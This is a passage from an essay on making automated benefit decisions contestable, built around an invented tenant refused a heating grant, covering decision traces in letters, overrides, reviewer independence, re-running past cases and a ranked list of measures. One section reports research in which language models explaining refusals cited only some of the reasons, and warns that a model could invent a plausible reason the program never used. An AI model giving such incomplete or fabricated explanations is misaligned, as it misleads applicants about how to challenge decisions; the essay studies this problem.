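Ana can use the list of payments to check the facts. If the answer had gone against her, she could use the officer's reasons about her brother to dispute how the office applied the rule. The paragraph on the Act gives her an argument about how the law was encoded. A tenant who objected to the rule itself, perhaps because she shares a flat, would at least learn which section to complain about.

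The office could explain how it reads the Act only if somebody there had noticed that the Act could be read more than one way. A program that printed every fact it used would have listed the payment dates, 1 March and 31 March, even if nobody had noticed. From those dates, an adviser could have worked out that February's wage had counted towards March.

Software can fill in much of such a letter from the decision trace. *Digisprudence* (Diver, 2022) describes a similar tool for Ethereum, a blockchain platform. A programmer writes a sentence with blanks above a piece of code, and the tool fills them with the values from each transaction. The sentence can misdescribe the code, so somebody has to check that they match. The French researchers' housing-benefit simulator already shows such explanations on screen. Most of the work is done once, when the office rewrites its templates and changes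 the program to keep the facts it used.

It also helps if a refusal says when the reason it gives is the only one, as in "Income is our only reason for refusing." *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) gives the example of a family applying for American public housing who have more than $100,000 in assets and own a suitable home, either of which disqualifies them. A language model explained the refusal by citing only the assets. This was true, but a family that reduced its assets and reapplied would be refused again because of the home.

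Arunkumar encoded the rules for food assistance and checked every combination of facts the rules allow. Of the 3,108 combinations that led to a refusal, 2,176 had two or more reasons, and in 95 per cent of those, no single reason was enough for an applicant to act on. These figures count possible combinations, not real applicants, so they don't show how often this happens in practice. When 20 language models explained refusals that had several reasons, the best model cited enough of them for the person to change the result 99 per cent of the time, and the worst did so 23 per cent of the time.

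An appeal can fail in the same way. If Ana's office had also decided that she didn't live alone but mentioned only her income, she could win the argument about her wages and still be denied benefits. A benefits program can avoid this without a language model by checking every condition instead of stopping at the first one the applicant fails.

### Letters that inform and letters that reassure

People seem to prefer reasons about their own case. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed 4,250 people in Germany three invented decisions, about moving an asylum seeker, allocating a daycare place and admitting a student. Participants learned that either a person or a computer had decided. Some saw no reasons, some only a statement that the decision followed the "applicable regulations", some the general criteria, and the rest the criteria with an explanation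 of the individual case.

Individual explanations made decisions seem fairer than abstract explanations or none. They improved ratings of computers' decisions more than humans', and in some cases closed the gap between the two. But the experiment measured only how fair decisions seemed, so it can't show whether explanations help people find mistakes. An office that used these ratings to choose its letters could choose one that leaves people satisfied with a wrong refusal.

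*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that automated explanations should give the agency's actual reasons and not a later justification "designed to discourage appeals", but concedes that explanations by human officials have the same problem. With hand-written rules, an agency can largely avoid this problem by taking the reasons directly from the program's trace. If it gave a language model only the result and asked for an explanation, the model could produce a plausible reason that the program never used.

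Many explanations describe only what would have changed the result. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish between getting a better decision next time, which they call recourse, and getting a past decision revoked. They argue that these explanations suit recourse but are an inefficient way to detect errors in data or computation.

Their remedy is to let people test their own changes, a limited number of times. They propose this for opaque machine-learning models, but it may work even better with written rules. On a page that held the facts of her claim, Ana could change the date of the first payment from 1 March to 28 February and see the refusal become a grant of 60. She would have found the hidden rule herself, even if nobody in the office knew it existed.

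People are entitled to know eligibility rules, and the office can still check payslips, so the risk that people would use such a page to find out what to lie about is a weak argument for hiding the rules. A fraud team could reasonably raise that concern about a system that scores people for suspicious behaviour. Where an agency has a good reason for secrecy, *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) suggests showing the system to a trusted third party that can examine both the whole system and disputed decisions.

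An office could test whether its letters inform people by planting a mistake in a sample letter and counting how many readers spot it. Arunkumar found that checking whether the stated reasons were correct was close to useless for spotting explanations that would leave the person refused again, which supports judging letters by what people can do with them.

### Rules that people can inspect

Diver wants designers to think about challenges before a system is running, as do Alfrink and colleagues. In *Digisprudence*, which is mostly about commercial software, Diver argues that code should offer people choice, delay and three kinds of transparency, and that its makers should be able to oversee and change it. Diver makes contestability the overarching requirement, because a person must always be able to take the matter to court. Alfrink and colleagues reviewed research from 2016 to 2021 and identified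 five features and six working practices, including tools for outside scrutiny and checks after launch.

Both are careful checklists, but neither shows that systems built this way treat people better. *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023) describes Alfrink's framework as not yet validated, and *Envisioning Contestability Loops* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2024) says that practitioners have evaluated little of the knowledge in this field so far.

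Diver's three kinds of transparency concern where code comes from, what it is for and what it does when it runs. Applied to the line that refused Ana, they might look like this:

```
income = all wages received between the first and last day of the month
    source:    office manual, paragraph 12 (not the Act)
    in force:  from 1 January
    purpose:   the payroll feed supplies payment dates
    doubt:     the Act does not say "earned" or "received"
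```

The note on the source would matter most to Ana, because a tribunal can disregard a manual more easily than an Act. Digital Aotearoa, a New Zealand group building a community library of coded law, says that government systems in many countries mix legal rules with operational ones, and that the operational rules sometimes contradict the law. The date matters if the rule has changed since the decision. OpenFisca and Catala already tie code to provisions, and the French housing-benefit project suggests that doing this in a new program has a modest cost. Adding such notes to millions of lines of old COBOL would cost far more.

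The letter's paragraph about Ana's brother depends on another change. The form would ask whether anyone else sleeps at the flat, how often, and whether that person has another home, instead of offering a box to tick. The program would then stop and send the doubtful answers to an officer.

This helps with disputes over how the rule applies to one person, but it takes an officer's time in each doubtful case. It can also hurt the applicant. Ana would have passed this condition by ticking the box, whereas an officer might decide that her brother lives with her. But she could then appeal against a reasoned decision, which is safer than an unexamined tick that the office could question a year later to reclaim its money.

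Publishing the code lets advisers look for mistakes that affect many people, provided that it is the version the office actually runs. The tests may be even more useful, since people who can't program can read them:

```
A tenant who lives alone earns 1,400 a month.
Her February wage arrives on 1 March and her March wage on 31 March.
Expected result for March: no grant.
```

The French tax administration has published most of its income-tax rules but not its lawyers' tests. OpenFisca publishes tests, but for a model that is not used to make payments. An office that published both its rules and its tests would have to check them for security risks and replace any real claimants' details with invented ones.

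Diver objects that publication only helps after the code has been written, and that if no outsider detects a problem, harmful code "will simply continue to operate". An office could partly address this by inviting claimants and advice workers to test the program before launch on awkward cases they remember. Someone who had once been paid twice in a month might well think of Ana's problem, which the design team missed. Such a test could also expose a bad rule while ministers still had time to change it.

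New Zealand's Better Rules team hoped to let people try draft rules through a simple interface but ran out of time. Digital Aotearoa wants communities to use its library to test government decisions against the law, but it reports no results. A few days with an advice charity would cost little compared with the software. Alfrink and colleagues warn that a single consultation can turn into "participation theater", and Diver argues that involving people in a design does not make it legitimate if they can't later challenge what it does.

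Alfrink and colleagues also suggest that agencies make contestability one of their conditions for accepting a system. For the heating grant, the office could require the contractor to show that the system pays Ana 60 when a reviewer allows her appeal, and refuse to pay the contractor if it can't.

### A review that can change the result

Ana phones the office in April and says her February wage should not count towards March. The reviewer needs the legal freedom to agree with her and a computer that can carry out the reviewer's decision. Alfrink and colleagues make a similar distinction between the authority to change a decision and the ability to do so.

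The heating-grant program allows only one exception, the hardship waiver. A sympathetic reviewer who agreed with Ana about her wages could record a waiver to get her paid, but that would store the wrong reason. The program would refuse her again the next time two wages arrived in one month, and nobody searching the records for disputes about pay dates would find her case. A proper override would have its own entry:

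```
change:      income for March, from 2,800 to 1,400
reason:      wages belong to the month in which the tenant earned them
decided by:  reviewer, 3 May
applies to:  March and all later months
```

Britain now has a limited override for double paydays in universal credit. A general override costs more to build and needs safeguards, such as a second signature for large amounts, against staff who might pay their friends. An override works for disputes about facts, application and encoding, but an office can't use it to avoid a rule that the statute plainly states.

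A reviewer who has the power to disagree with a computer may not use it. The Australian officers who checked each benefit cancellation never considered whether to cancel. As a safeguard, the office could give the reviewer the statute, the facts and Ana's objection, and ask for a written answer before showing the program's result. It could also include known mistakes in the reviewers' caseload and count how many they caught. Both safeguards would be easy to test, and an office should test them before relying on them, because a reviewer who expects the computer to be right may just reproduce the manual from memory.

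People who experience these systems seem unsure what a human in the process adds. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), Yurrita, Draws and colleagues told 267 people about Kim, an invented customer whose bank had refused a loan. They varied whether the bank explained the refusal, whether an employee checked cases the system was unsure about, and whether Kim could appeal. Some participants read that Kim could object and supply more information, and others read that a new person would decide the case again.

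Explanations made the information seem fairer, and a right to appeal made the procedure seem fairer. There was no evidence that the employee's checks affected fairness at all. Even the right to appeal had limits, as ratings on a scale from −3 to 3 show:

| What Kim could do | Did Kim have a voice? | Could Kim influence the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1.84 | −1.69 |
| Object and add information | −0.81 | −1.21 |
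| Ask a new person to decide | −0.65 | −1.30 |

Participants still thought, on average, that Kim had little voice or influence. Some wanted to discuss the decision with a person, which neither kind of appeal offered. Participants were judging a stranger's loan from a short description, so a benefit claimant might feel differently about their own case. The ratings also don't show whether appeals corrected any mistakes.

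In a later experiment, reported in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) asked 223 people about a city looking for illegal holiday rentals. Participants rated a human working with a computer as more able and more benevolent than a computer alone. Whether the computer used written rules or a statistical model had no clear effect on how much integrity they saw in the decision-maker, so an office should not expect claimants to trust a program more because somebody wrote its rules by hand.

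Interviews give a better idea of what a review should offer. In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people who had rented out their homes how they would contest an accusation from a system that Amsterdam had proposed. The interviewees wanted help understanding the decision, support from the authority and from other people in the same position, and to know who was responsible. An authority that puts a name and phone number in its letters also needs staff to answer the calls.

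Relying on websites left people out in both Michigan and Arkansas, which is one reason to let people dispute decisions without a computer. A phone line, a postal address and a service counter cost money every year, but they let people start any kind of dispute. American cardholders already dispute charges in writing.

#### Paying quickly and recovering slowly

Human review takes time, and some participants in the loan experiment liked automation because it was fast. Diver thinks designers should sometimes slow software down on purpose. He borrows the term "desirable inefficiency" from Paul Ohm and Jonathan Frankle, whose examples include a phone that locks for longer after each wrong passcode to keep out thieves, even though the delay annoys owners who forget their passcode.

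The best time for a benefits office to build in a delay is before it takes money back. Suppose an official calculator left out a condition, so Ana was overpaid 720, and the office now demands the money. If she challenges the demand, the system could suspend recovery until a reviewer decides. American welfare recipients have a similar protection until their hearing.

Some people would challenge a debt only to postpone paying it. Waiting three months for 720 would cost the office about 7 in interest at 4 per cent a year, plus a share of the debts it could never collect. A wrong recovery would cost Ana a year of heating grants. A deadline for the review would limit abuse and stop the office from leaving her in doubt indefinitely. Suspending recovery would not help her with the March refusal, because the office has paid her nothing and she needs a quick decision.

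### After a ruling on double pay months

Suppose the reviewer sides with the manual, Ana appeals, and the tribunal holds that wages belong to the month in which a tenant earns them. The office pays her 60, but it could leave its rule unchanged for everyone else, as the Australian government did after hundreds of Robodebt rulings. A simple rule would prevent this by requiring the office, within a fixed time, either to appeal against the ruling or to apply it to everyone.

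To apply it, the office first changes the line of code and the manual. It also rewrites the published test so that the expected result for March is a grant of 60. If a developer later brought back the old reading by accident, the test would fail. The office then goes back through its records:

```
for each month since the Act took effect:
    for each tenant refused because of income:
        count each wage in the month in which the tenant earned it
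        check every condition again, using the rules for that month
        if the tenant qualifies: pay 60 and send an explanation
```

The new reading doesn't only help people. Consider two tenants whose employers paid them on 31 January, 1 March and 31 March, so that nothing arrived in February:

| Monthly wage | Month | Wages counted when received | Wages counted when earned | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
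| 1,400 | February | 0, so the office paid | 1,400, so a grant was due | None |
| 1,400 | March | 2,800, so the office refused | 1,400, so a grant was due | 60 underpaid |
| 1,600 | February | 0, so the office paid | 1,600, so no grant was due | 60 overpaid |
| 1,600 | March | 3,200, so the office refused | 1,600, so no grant was due | None |

The office should pay the tenant on 1,400 and let the tenant on 1,600 keep the money, because she reported her wages honestly and the office made the mistake. If Ana's victory put her neighbours in debt, advisers would also have a reason not to bring the next challenge.

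The records may not be good enough to do this automatically. The old program needed only payment dates, so the office may not know which month each wage was for. Suppose the fault affected 1,000 tenants, and employers' records settle 700 of the cases. The office can pay those tenants 60 each straight away, or 42,000 in total. If each of the other 300 cases took an hour and a half, the British estimate for correcting a double payday by hand, the work would take 450 hours. Accepting a tenant's signed statement would probably be cheaper for a payment of 60.

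People who never applied because a calculator or a friend told them they earned too much will not appear in the records. To reach them, the office would have to advertise the change and ask advice centres to pass it on. Alfrink and colleagues recommend publicising individual appeals so that people can compare their treatment with that of others, which would help here too.

Michigan reviewed thousands of its computer's fraud findings, which shows that an agency can revisit old decisions in bulk. In Britain, by contrast, Danielle Johnson's victory did not automatically correct other claimants' decisions.

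An agency can re-run a case only if it has kept records from the start. Alfrink and colleagues recommend storing the inputs, rules and system state for every decision. The person challenging the decision also needs access to these records. Diver describes how the British Post Office accused its branch managers of theft and fraud when its Horizon accounting system, which had many bugs, showed money missing. English courts presumed that computers worked properly unless there was evidence otherwise. But Horizon cut off the managers' access to the relevant logs as soon as it detected a shortfall, so they could not get that evidence. According to Diver, the courts wrongly convicted more than 900 people.

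### If the office can't afford everything

For an office with an existing program and a small budget, this order seems sensible:

| Order | Measure | Disputes it helps | Main cost | Nearest working example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reviewers free to depart from the code | Facts, application, encoding | Staff time and training | Independent benefits tribunals |
| 2 | An override that the payment system can carry out | Facts, application, encoding | Software changes and fraud checks | Britain's power to move a wage between periods |
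| 3 | Re-running past cases after a ruling | Encoding | Record-keeping and back payments | Michigan's review of fraud findings |
| 4 | Suspending recovery during a challenge | Any dispute over a debt | Late or lost repayments | US welfare payments before a hearing |
| 5 | A decision trace in the letter | Facts, application, encoding | New templates | The French housing-benefit simulator, on screen only |
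| 6 | A route that needs no computer | All | Phone and counter staff | Written disputes over US card charges |
| 7 | Testing by claimants and advocates | Encoding, sometimes the rule itself | A few days before each launch | New Zealand planned it but ran out of time |
| 8 | A provision and date for each line | Encoding | Lawyers' and programmers' time | Catala and OpenFisca |
| 9 | Stopping at open terms | Application | An officer's time in doubtful cases | The British Nationality Act program |
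| 10 | Publishing the running code and its tests | Encoding | Security checks and upkeep | French income-tax rules, without the tests |

The ranking relies more on past failures than on experiments, which have mostly measured how fair people feel a process is. Reviewers who are free to disagree with the program and a working override come first because the other measures achieve little without them. If the reviewer had to repeat the program's answer, even a letter that explained the decision perfectly would only help Ana understand why she was going to lose.

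The next priority is re-running past cases after a successful appeal, because so few people appeal. Hardly any Robodebt cases reached the tribunal, so even a much better letter would have left most people without a ruling. If one person's successful appeal corrects every decision affected by the same error, the others don't need to be as persistent or well informed. Suspending debt recovery during a dispute requires little more than a flag in the payment system, and it prevents harm that a later refund may not repair, such as losing a home.

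The trace ranks above publication because it reaches the person affected, while published code helps only if somebody reads it. Publication would rank higher for a system with unnoticed coding errors, like the one in Arkansas. Stopping at open terms ranks low because it takes staff time in every doubtful case and would not have caught the phrase that lost Ana her grant.

An office buying new software should make claimant testing a high priority and require the override, the records and the links to the law in the contract. These are much harder to add later, as the British government argued when claimants wanted it to change how universal credit handled double paydays.
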